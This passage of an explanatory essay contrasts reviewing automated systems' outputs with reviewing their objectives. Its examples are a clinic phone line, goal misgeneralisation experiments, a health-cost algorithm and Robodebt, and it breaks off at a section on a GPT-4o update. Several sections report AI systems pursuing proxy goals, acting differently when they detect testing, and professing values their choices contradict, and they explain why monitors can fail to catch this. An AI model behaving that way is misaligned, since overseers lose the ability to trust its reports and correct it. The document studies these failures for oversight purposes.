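# Can people keep questioning what automated systems aim at, and not only what they produce?

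## What is the difference between questioning an output and questioning an objective?

Automated systems now do much of the work that used to need a person's judgement, such as scoring loan applications, sorting job candidates and answering patients' telephone calls. Newer systems called *agents* carry out whole tasks through many actions of their own choosing. Most checks on automated systems are a form of *output review*, which means checking individual results, decisions or actions against a given standard. For example, someone takes a sample of decisions, compares each one with a rule or a target, and corrects those that miss. *Objective review* means asking what a system aims at and whether it should aim at that.

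For the purposes of review, a system pursues an aim, or is "trying" to do something, when its behaviour keeps tending towards some result even as circumstances change. This definition does not require machines to have wishes.

Reviewing a system's outputs means judging them against a standard the reviewer accepts, while reviewing its objective means questioning that standard. Both kinds of review can use exactly the same data.

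### A clinic's telephone line

Patients at a hypothetical clinic can't get through by phone in the mornings, so the manager buys an automated phone system and has the supplier set it up to shorten calls. Some months later, reviewers listen to 100 calls. The system handled 98 of them by the script, and the average call now lasts 6 minutes, down from 9. The system passes on both counts. But the share of patients who ring back about the same problem has risen from 10% to 30% over the same period.

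A reviewer who listens to individual calls cannot learn that last number from them. When the same patient calls again on Thursday, she treats it as a new call, and both calls end politely and on script. If she is conscientious, she will spend her afternoon on the two calls that went off script.

Somebody reviewing the objective would first ask why the clinic wanted shorter calls, and then calculate how much time the change freed on the phone lines. Suppose that each returning patient rings back once and that repeat calls last as long as the others. Before the change, 1,000 patients made 1,100 calls and took up 9,900 minutes. Now they make 1,300 calls and take up 7,800 minutes. The lines are freer by about a fifth, rather than the third that the average call length suggests, and 300 patients now have to ring twice where 100 did before. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the second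 calls are about (a lost prescription, or a chest pain that wasn't discussed in the first call) and on what the clinic thinks its phone line is for, neither of which can be worked out from these figures.

If the clinic adds repeat calls to its checklist, ordinary output review will catch the problem. But somebody first has to notice that call length leaves out repeat calls and decide that they matter, which means reviewing the objective. The longer checklist then becomes the given standard, with omissions of its own.

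### Three things that "the objective" can mean

People who argue about a system's objective are often talking about different things. The *stated purpose* is what the people responsible say the system is for, a looser idea than the "intended purpose" of EU law. At the clinic, it might be that patients get the help they need by phone, without a long wait. The *specified objective* is the measurable target, rule or reward that people build or train the system to meet. At the clinic, this is average call length. Call length is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of something harder to measure. People are often tempted to treat the measure as the goal, which researchers call surrogation.

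The *learned objective* is what a trained system actually pursues. Bugs aside, it rarely needs separate attention when engineers write every rule by hand. But training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and quite different aims can score equally well on the training examples. A phone system trained to keep calls short might learn to answer questions quickly, or it might learn to discourage callers from asking a second one.

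In the clinic as described, the fault lies in the specified objective, because call length was a poor measure of whether patients got help. The purpose was sound, and as far as one can tell from the figures, the system did what the supplier set it up to do.

If the story were slightly different, the fault would lie elsewhere. Suppose the clinic had trained the system to settle each problem in one call, using recordings of simple requests such as repeat prescriptions, where the calls that settled the problem were also short. The system could have learned to pursue short calls instead, and nobody would notice until callers had harder problems. The fault would then be in the objective the system learned, since the clinic's target was fine. Or suppose the manager had said from the start that the purpose was to cut costs, whatever happened to patients. A target of short calls might serve that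 purpose well, and the system might meet the target faithfully, so people would need to question the purpose itself.

All of these cases raise two questions. The *fidelity question* is whether the system pursues the aim people gave it, and the *merit question* is whether that aim is the right one. The fidelity question has a factual answer, though it may be hard to find. Answering the merit question takes a judgement about what matters and to whom. Facts about repeat calls are relevant to that judgement but are not enough to settle it.

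It also helps to state whether "the aim that people gave it" means the specified objective or the stated purpose. The clinic's system is faithful to the specified objective but not to the stated purpose, so the supplier and the patients can keep disagreeing about whether it works and both be right.

### Single and double loops

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris made much the same distinction in the 1970s. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) uses the example of a thermostat that turns the heat on and off to keep a room at 68 °F. He calls this single-loop learning because nobody questions the underlying program. Double-loop learning would be the thermostat questioning its order to hold 68 °F. He thought most organisational learning was single-loop, and his list of things designed for it includes management information systems, quality control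 systems and the audits of those quality control systems. At the clinic, such an audit could mean hiring a second team to listen again to the calls the first team had passed. This would make the output review more reliable, but it would bring nobody closer to asking about the patients who ring back.

Argyris's example comes from his own consulting. The top managers of a large newspaper were locked in win-lose competition with one another, and most of them insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix it. Argyris doubted this but helped them get both. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones were now hidden in the new system. The managers who had most opposed working on the rivalry admitted that the system had made it less likely that anyone would deal with it. This is a single case, reported by the consultant whose prediction it supported,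 so it illustrates his claim more than it tests it.

The mechanism he proposes is still plausible. People at the top of an organisation need figures they can compare across many settings, and such figures, like average call length, record the results of a process but not the process itself.

Argyris also distinguishes "espoused theories", which people say govern their actions, from "theories-in-use", which actually do. Managers knew about this gap in human organisations long before anyone trained an automated system, and it closely resembles the gap between a system's official purpose and what it pursues in practice.

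### Verification and validation

Engineers make a similar distinction between verification and validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in the setting where people will use it. NASA wants project teams to keep asking throughout the design, "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?"

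A product can pass verification and fail validation, like the one the clinic bought. According to NASA's *Product Validation*, this tends to lead to delay, extensive rework, bargaining with the customer and, in some cases, cancellation.

In a talk to systems engineers, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) applied both words to the requirements as well as the finished product, which gives four questions. The answers for the clinic are as follows.

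| Question | At the clinic |
|---|---|
| Is the requirement itself correct and complete? | It is clear and easy to measure, but incomplete |
| Does the requirement represent what the customer needs? | No: it leaves out whether patients get help |
| Does the product satisfy the requirement? | Yes: 9 minutes became 6 |
| Does the product meet the need in real use? | Doubtful: 30% of patients ring back |

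Before the clinic spent any money, anyone could have asked whether the requirement matched the need. That makes the talk's distinction useful, because NASA advises that the earlier a team finds a design problem, the less it costs to fix.

Validation still falls short of objective review in that it checks a product against its stated purpose without questioning that purpose. NASA has engineers compare the product with "baselined stakeholder expectations", a settled record of what the customer and other interested parties want, and tells them not to make corrections that conflict with this record without consulting those parties first. This is sensible discipline for an engineer. But if the clinic's board had recorded cheaper phone service as the only expectation, and nobody had counted patients among the stakeholders, a system that wore patients down until they stopped ringing would pass validation.

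The *System Validation* entry in SEBoK, a reference wiki for engineers, bases verification on truth and validation on value judgement, with the caveat that the comparison may vary with context. This is close to the difference between fidelity and merit. The match isn't perfect, because much of validation is fact-finding about how a product behaves in use.

### In, on and over the loop

Writing on AI oversight mostly classifies arrangements by where the person stands in relation to the system's "loop", its cycle of taking in information, deciding and acting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where a user has to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training.

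*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defines a human *in* the loop as someone who approves each of a coding agent's consequential actions before it runs, and a human *on* the loop as someone who watches alerts or a dashboard and steps in only on exceptions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the second definition more precise by requiring that the system by default produce its decisions without the human, and that the human be able to prevent, modify or override them. A receptionist who clears each of the phone system's answers before the patient hears it is in the loop, while a supervisor who watches a screen and cuts in when a call goes badly is on the loop.

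Both of them judge calls, but neither has the job of asking why calls should be short. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, describes this division of labour for narrow tools that produce a score or a classification. The human leaves the tool's workings alone and decides only whether its output makes sense in the wider context. The paper presents this arrangement as workable for narrow tools, but argues that it fails once a general-purpose system takes over the analysis itself.

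*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examines a public collection of agent set-ups, 36% of which include human approval, concentrated on actions that are destructive, financial, external or in live production. These approvals are a reasonable guard against a single disastrous action. But a badly chosen objective does its damage through thousands of actions that each look harmless, so none of them would trigger this kind of approval.

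The third position is *over* the loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) say the person there sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Objective review usually ends up in this position because the aim is part of the job and because a figure like the clinic's 30% exists only in the aggregate. They describe a characteristic weakness for each position. When the volume is high, people in the loop slide into rubber-stamping through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. People on the loop lose vigilance, and people over the loop notice harm to individuals late.

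The label "over the loop" also tends to hide that a person in this role may never question the objective. A manager can set a call-length target in January and confirm in June that the average has come down, without ever asking whether calls should be shorter. She has reviewed only an output, the average across many calls.

The labels for these roles also vary, so what a person may ask and decide is a better guide than the role's name. The *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC), uses "human-over-the-loop" for a supervisory role that others would call "on the loop". *Human Agency and Oversight*, which repeats definitions from an EU expert group, counts intervention during a system's design as "on the loop". It adds a "human-in-command", who oversees the system's broader social and ethical impact and decides when and how to use it. This role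 comes nearest to objective review because its powers extend beyond the system's results to its use.

### When objective review is meaningful

An organisation can hold a yearly "review of objectives" that could never change any of them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it, which creates an illusion of control. They hold that overseers need relevant information, the ability to notice and interpret it, the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. They were writing about risky behaviour, but applied to aims, their requirements mean roughly that someone can see the aim, understand it, dispute it and get it changed.

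At the clinic, seeing the aim means that someone other than the supplier can find out that the system works towards shorter calls. A brochure that promises "efficient call handling" isn't specific enough to show this. Understanding the aim means knowing what the target leaves out and what the system does to meet it.

People need a way to dispute an objective. A receptionist who keeps hearing from the same callers probably knows about the problem before any analyst does, but her knowledge is of little use unless she can report it, without risking her job, to someone who has to respond.

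Changing a system's aim requires both authority and technical means. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a condition called tracing, which philosophers first proposed for autonomous weapons. It requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A manager whose name is on the contract but who can neither follow what the system does nor alter it doesn't meet that condition. When a trained system's target is rewritten on paper, someone must also retrain the system and then ask the fidelity question again of the result.

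People can question an objective without succeeding in changing it. The clinic might listen to the receptionist's objection, weigh the 2,100 minutes saved per thousand patients against the 200 more who have to ring twice, and keep call length as its target. It would still have reviewed its objective, as long as someone in the discussion could have changed the target.

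## Can a system's objective be worked out from its outputs?

Only in part. A system's outputs can rule out objectives that would have led to different outputs, but they can't decide between two objectives that would have led to the same ones. Collecting more outputs of the same kind doesn't change this, as a short calculation with Bayes' rule shows. (Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence.)

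The version of the clinic's phone system that learned from recordings of simple requests may have learned to settle each caller's problem, as the clinic intended, or to keep calls short. Suppose the reviewers think these equally likely, so the odds are 1:1. After each test call they multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what they observed if the system aims to settle problems, divided by its probability if the system aims to keep calls short. They make 10,000 test calls asking for repeat prescriptions. The system would give the same quick, correct answer every time under either objective, so each call multiplies the odds by 1, and after 10,000 correct answers the odds are still 1:1.

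Then a reviewer rings with a problem that takes 15 minutes to sort out. A system that aims to settle problems would stay on the line with probability 0.95, say, and one that aims at short calls would do so with probability 0.05. The system stays on the line. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so this call moves the odds from 1:1 to 19:1 in favor of the system aiming to settle problems.

A system that gave a wrong answer in one call out of a hundred would have had almost no chance of getting through the 10,000 calls without an error (0.99 to the power of 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴). But the calls gave the reviewers no evidence about which of the two remaining candidates was the system's objective. If the reviewers had started at 4:1 in favour of the intended objective, they would still have been at 4:1 after the last call.

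### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Researchers first studied this problem in *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *reward function* gives a number to each step, and a *policy* is the rule by which the system picks an action in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that gives zero at every step, because every policy is then equally good.

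A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had described a large family of reward functions that share their best policies. Starting from a reward function R, anyone can write down a different one, R′, with the formula

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a step and s′ the situation after it. Φ, the "potential", can be any function that gives each situation a number. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a reward's value that remains if the reward comes one step later.

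Over a whole run, the added terms come to the same total whichever route is taken. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ assigns 10 to the start of a phone call, 50 to the middle and 0 to the end. Moving from the start to the middle earns an extra 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35 points. Moving from the middle to the end then loses 50, which counts as 45 because it comes a step later, so the total is −10. A call that goes straight from start to end also gets 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The best route under R is therefore still the best under R′, but someone who read only R′ might think its designers valued the middle of a call.

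The 1999 paper also proves that no other change, apart from rescaling by a positive factor, is sure to be safe without further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to all changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

This kind of ambiguity is mostly harmless for a reviewer, since the same actions are best under R and R′ even if circumstances change. Reward functions that agree in the situations the reviewer has seen but disagree elsewhere are a more serious problem. In principle, more varied observation can solve it. Russell observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments resolves the ambiguity if the agent keeps some randomness in its choices.

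### Telling aims from mistakes

These results assume an agent that is good at achieving its aims. Suppose the phone system ends a call while the patient is still describing chest pain. It may aim to keep calls short and have succeeded, or it may aim to settle problems and have wrongly classified this one as settled.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how far behaviour alone can separate the two explanations. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the agent's biases and errors. Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward.

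Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such an absurd planner. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they argue that absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one such pair, the agent gets a point for whatever it does. Any sensible explanation of the agent also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the agent has the opposite aim and plans against it. Further observation can't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows exactly how the agent acts.

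The argument about simplicity depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as one. Their conclusion also applies only to inference from behaviour alone. If the observer assumes, for example, that the agent is competent at such tasks, most of the absurd pairs are ruled out. People make such assumptions about each other every day and often agree on who is being irrational. It is less clear that the same assumptions suit a trained system, which may handle a hard question well and then fail an easy one for no reason a person would recognise. So reviewers who dismiss the chest-pain call as "a mistake" have already assumed something about the system's aim.

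### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report what they describe as the first demonstrations of a trained system that keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. They trained agents on simple video games in which a program generates new levels, so that an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few. Then they changed one feature of the game and watched where the agent went.

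| Game | What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A coin, always at the right-hand end | The coin was at a random place | Ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze, first version | Cheese, always in the upper right corner | The cheese was at a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow diagonal line | The maze held a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
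| Keys and chests | Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Keys outnumbered chests two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The CoinRun agent still dodged enemies and obstacles on its way past the coin. Its training reward had also been correct, giving 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. But "get the coin" and "go to the right" had required the same moves in every training level, just as the two objectives for the phone system predicted the same 10,000 answers. It's hard even to say that the agent went wrong in the second maze, because its training didn't determine whether the colour or the shape mattered.

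In CoinRun, when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in the first maze, where the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that automated methods for designing training levels also help. In all these cases, training has to include situations where the right goal and the proxy lead to different actions. That is easy when somebody knows which proxy to worry about, as the designers of these experiments did.

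Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose two objectives have the same best policies in every training situation, and training may produce any agent that does as well as possible in those situations. Then training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective in other situations.

One of their examples concerns output review itself. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to report what the engineer would think of the code rather than whether it is correct. The two answers differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where she most needs help. The problem is worse if her labels contain errors with a learnable pattern, because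 in their model every agent capable enough to do its best in training then predicts her opinion.

The result about perfect labels holds only if training is equally likely to produce any of the equally capable agents. In practice, training tends to favour whatever is easier to learn. That may be the intended goal, but in CoinRun it was running to the right.

### The same ambiguity in language models

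For years the evidence came mainly from small agents in games, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralisation with the coin example. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) now provides a close parallel in language models. In the study, models acted as dispatchers who choose one of five ships for a trade route. Before learning the task, one model trained on a large body of invented documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on the same 8,192 examples of the task, and in every example the ship that the charter required was also the most profitable one.

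On new cases where the two motives would lead to choosing different ships, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The shared examples fit both motives, so the earlier reading determined which one each model followed. After Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time.

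After the change, the charter model's choices reversed, but its replies in ordinary conversation discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before. Reviewers therefore could not rely on asking the model about its objective.

In a related test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. A model that had read about the charter and one that hadn't both followed those five almost perfectly. On the other two rules, the model that had read about the charter scored 53% and the other scored 19%. With a smaller model, the scores were 37% and 26%. Testing only the five demonstrated rules would not have revealed these differences.

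The task is fictional, and Baines and colleagues caution that their training methods may differ from those of leading developers. The experiment shows that this can happen in models of up to about 110 billion parameters, but not how often it happens in products people use.

Evidence about *emergent misalignment* is less direct. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow domain, such as harmful advice, makes it misbehave much more broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with goal misgeneralisation as an example of unexpected generalisation. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the misbehaviour varies across test questions, so good answers to one set of questions are weak evidence about answers to another. Such broad misbehaviour does not necessarily mean that the model has acquired a single new aim.

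Testing is also harder if a system's behaviour depends on signs that someone is testing it. For example, the clinic's reviewers might always ring from the same office number. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that under such conditions a finite set of behavioural tests can't single out one account of the system's aims, only a group of accounts that predict the same test results. A system can behave this way without intending to deceive anybody, if its training tied some behaviour to a feature that test calls happen to share. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that such tests can still expose failures but can't guarantee good behaviour outside the test.

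### Two runs with the same record

In the cases so far, the candidates differ in what the system has learned. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider cases where the difference lies in the world around the system. Their Proposition 1 concerns a monitor that reads only the system's internal record, which they define as every input, state, output and log that the system itself can read. If two possible runs leave the same record, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, no such monitor can certify both runs correctly.

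The proof is that the monitor receives the same record from both runs and must therefore give the same verdict, but the correct verdicts differ. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not solve this.

In one of their examples, a coding agent must update a particular online service, which it can reach only through an alias, a name that points to a service. In one run the alias points to the right service, and in the other it points to a different one. The agent issues the same commands and receives the same replies in both runs, so both records appear to show a successful update. Telling the two runs apart requires information from outside the records, such as a trusted statement of where the alias points.

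The clinic could face the same problem. Two calls might both end with the patient saying thank you and the phone system marking the matter as settled. One patient is fine, but the other goes to hospital that evening with the complaint they called about. If the phone system receives no data about the hospital visit, its records of the two calls can match in every relevant detail.

Nearly everything here depends on the premise that such a pair of runs exists, and Li and colleagues accept that somebody has to establish this for each deployment. It fails wherever the record settles the matter, as it can when the goal is only that a program compiles. The proposition also concerns error-free, yes-or-no certification. A monitor that is right 99% of the time could still be very useful, and Li and colleagues say that statistical monitoring keeps its value under stated conditions. (They also calculate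 how far apart checks can be on a long task.)

Their record includes the system's internal states, so better tools for reading those states wouldn't solve this problem. Such tools might help with the CoinRun agent, where the difference is in what the agent learned, but the clinic would need information from the hospital.

### Getting more out of outputs

A system's outputs are still evidence about its objective, provided that the possible objectives predict different outputs. Reviewers have some control over this because they can choose which situations to test. Suppose a system that handles calls might aim either to settle problems or to keep calls short, and the two objectives predict different outputs in only one ordinary call in a thousand. A random sample of 100 calls then has about a 90% chance of missing all such calls. A reviewer who already has both objectives in mind can make one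 of these calls herself right away.

Langosco and colleagues needed a second round of such testing for CoinRun. Moving the coin had shown that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but "move right" and "move to the end wall" both still fitted its behaviour. So they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, it carried on to the right. But the "critic", the part of the same system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. The two parts had learned different proxies, so a trained system does not necessarily have a single objective.

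Each of these tests required a person to think of the rival objective first. The 95:5 in the calculation above compares only two candidates, so the test would not rule out a third objective that also predicts a long, patient call. Trying many varied situations offers some protection against rivals nobody has thought of, but no finite number of situations can rule out all of them.

Looking at many calls together can distinguish between possible objectives that look the same in a single call. For example, a system that only keeps calls short should leave more patients ringing back than one that solves their problems. The phone log doesn't record how many patients gave up on the phone and went to hospital, so the clinic has to compare the log with outside data to find out. In *alignment audits*, investigators look for aims that a model's developers did not intend, and they also examine the model's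 internal workings for evidence.

All of this addresses the fidelity question. Even if the clinic could prove that its system pursues short calls, as the supplier set it up to do, the proof would not show whether short calls are a good thing to pursue. The impossibility results don't show this either, because they take some reward, goal or standard as given and concern whether an observer can identify it or check that a system keeps to it. Li and colleagues say explicitly that their framework takes its standard from the person or institution with the authority to set it, and they leave it to society to judge whether that standard is legitimate.

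## What has happened where outputs were checked and the objective was not?

The clinic's phone line is hypothetical, but a health-care company, a government and an AI developer have had similar problems with real systems. Each time, people checked results while a fault in the specified objective went uncorrected, for a few days in one case and about five years in another.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

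Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used of these products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The product was Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

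The software's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs. Its specified objective was to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. Cost looked like a reasonable proxy because sick people generally cost more, insurers already had the figures, and hospitals ran the programmes partly to save money.

The industry judged such tools by how accurately they predicted cost, as did a Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. By that standard, the software also treated Black and White patients alike. It didn't use race as an input, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

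Obermeyer and colleagues had access to a large academic hospital's records for 2013 to 2015, including the software's risk scores, the data used to calculate them, the target the software was predicting, and the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get all of this. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

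The gap arises because the software uses the cost of care as a proxy for illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical obstacles such as transport and work, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. Whatever the causes, software that predicts cost accurately will understate how ill Black patients are.

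To estimate how this affected selection, they simulated a cut-off at the 97th percentile, swapping White patients just above it for sicker Black patients just below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure describes an ideal in which equal scores mean equal health, and no retrained algorithm achieved it.

In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of changing the target. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race as an input, and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

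| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the target it was trained on, but none did badly on the others. Someone comparing them on accuracy alone would have had little reason to worry about which to choose, yet the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. Accuracy also can't determine which target is right, because that depends on how much the programme is meant to save money and how much it is meant to care for the sickest people.

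The hospital also referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who saw further information about each one and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9%. A doctor looking at one patient and one score cannot easily notice that the same score means different things for different groups.

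Outside researchers noticed the fault and reported it to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the existing software but training it on an index that combined health with cost. With this change, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the study appeared, such a change to the product was still planned for a future round of development.

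In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth and told it to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, the company replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", and that the product also flags gaps in care, which doctors can then address. The first part of the reply was accurate, but it addressed whether the model met its objective, and the regulators had asked whether that objective was a good one.

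### Robodebt

Australians on many welfare benefits report their income every fortnight, because their earnings can reduce their payment for that fortnight. "Robodebt" is the nickname of an automated scheme that ran from 2015 to 2020. Its stated purpose was to recover overpayments from people who had reported too little income.

Before the scheme, the government already compared people's reports with tax records, but a compliance officer then reviewed the most suspicious files by hand and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, by the Australian judge Kyrou (2024), describes the system that replaced this process. It took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the average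 suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or their explanation didn't satisfy the department, it assumed they owed the money and added a 10% "recovery fee".

The specified objective was therefore to claim back any overpayment that the averaged income implied. Suppose, using simplified, made-up rates, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $200 a fortnight without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. A student works for 10 fortnights of the year at $2,600 a fortnight and claims no benefit for them. For the other 16 fortnights she has no work, truthfully reports no income, and correctly receives 16 × $600 = $9,600.

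The tax office has her income for the year as $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Someone who really earned that much each fortnight would have their benefit cut by $400, half of the $800 above the limit, leaving $200. The system would calculate that she was due only $3,200 for those 16 fortnights and therefore owed $6,400. With the fee, she would be billed $7,040, although she actually owes nothing.

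The arithmetic is correct, so an auditor who checked whether the system had followed its rule would have passed the case. The rule would even have given the right answer for someone who earned exactly $1,000 every fortnight. It gave wrong answers for people with irregular earnings, and The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

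The main review of outputs was at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later examined the results of those challenges, and Kyrou summarises its findings. Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 first-tier decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging. About 114 others accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. First-tier hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions.

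In March 2017 a tribunal member, Professor Carney, set aside a debt and held that averaging tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address specific legal questions. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered. Afterwards it concluded that it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, but in later cases it didn't tell the tribunal about it.

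The department treated the other adverse rulings in much the same way. It never took one to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions usually became public, and it kept averaging because some tribunal members had accepted the method. In May 2018 someone reviewing one ruling recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Royal Commission found that the head of the department was never told about the adverse decisions.

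Many of these tribunal members went beyond checking outputs and identified the fault in the rule itself. But they could only decide the debt in front of them. A successful appeal could help the person who brought it, while the system kept sending the same kind of bill to people who didn't appeal.

In December 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own lawyers advised that averaging income was inconsistent with the legislation, but the government went ahead without changing the law. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, also gave a warning in 2017, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The government that later published the inquiry's findings said ministers had also ignored victims, public servants and community organisations. Those ministers were its political opponents, but the tribunal record also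 suggests that warnings were ignored.

The objective changed only after the Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government settled a class action, reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, and ended the scheme, and the prime minister apologised. IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) reports that the government repaid about A$746 million to 381,000 people and wrote off about A$1.75 billion.

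The Royal Commission's criticism went beyond legality. According to a passage of its report reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, averaging treated people as having income when they had none and as not needing support when they did. Averaging ignores which fortnights were bad, so it is hard to reconcile with a benefit meant to support people in those fortnights.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including publishing first-tier rulings that have wider consequences, bringing them to senior officials' attention, and letting independent experts examine the business rules behind automated decisions. Kyrou thought that if the law then before parliament had already been in force, the tribunal would have acted on the scheme by March 2017. He acknowledged that the department could still have avoided a guiding decision by offering to settle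 the case, which would have corrected one more output but left the method unchanged.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response. The specified objective consists of all these signals and their weights.

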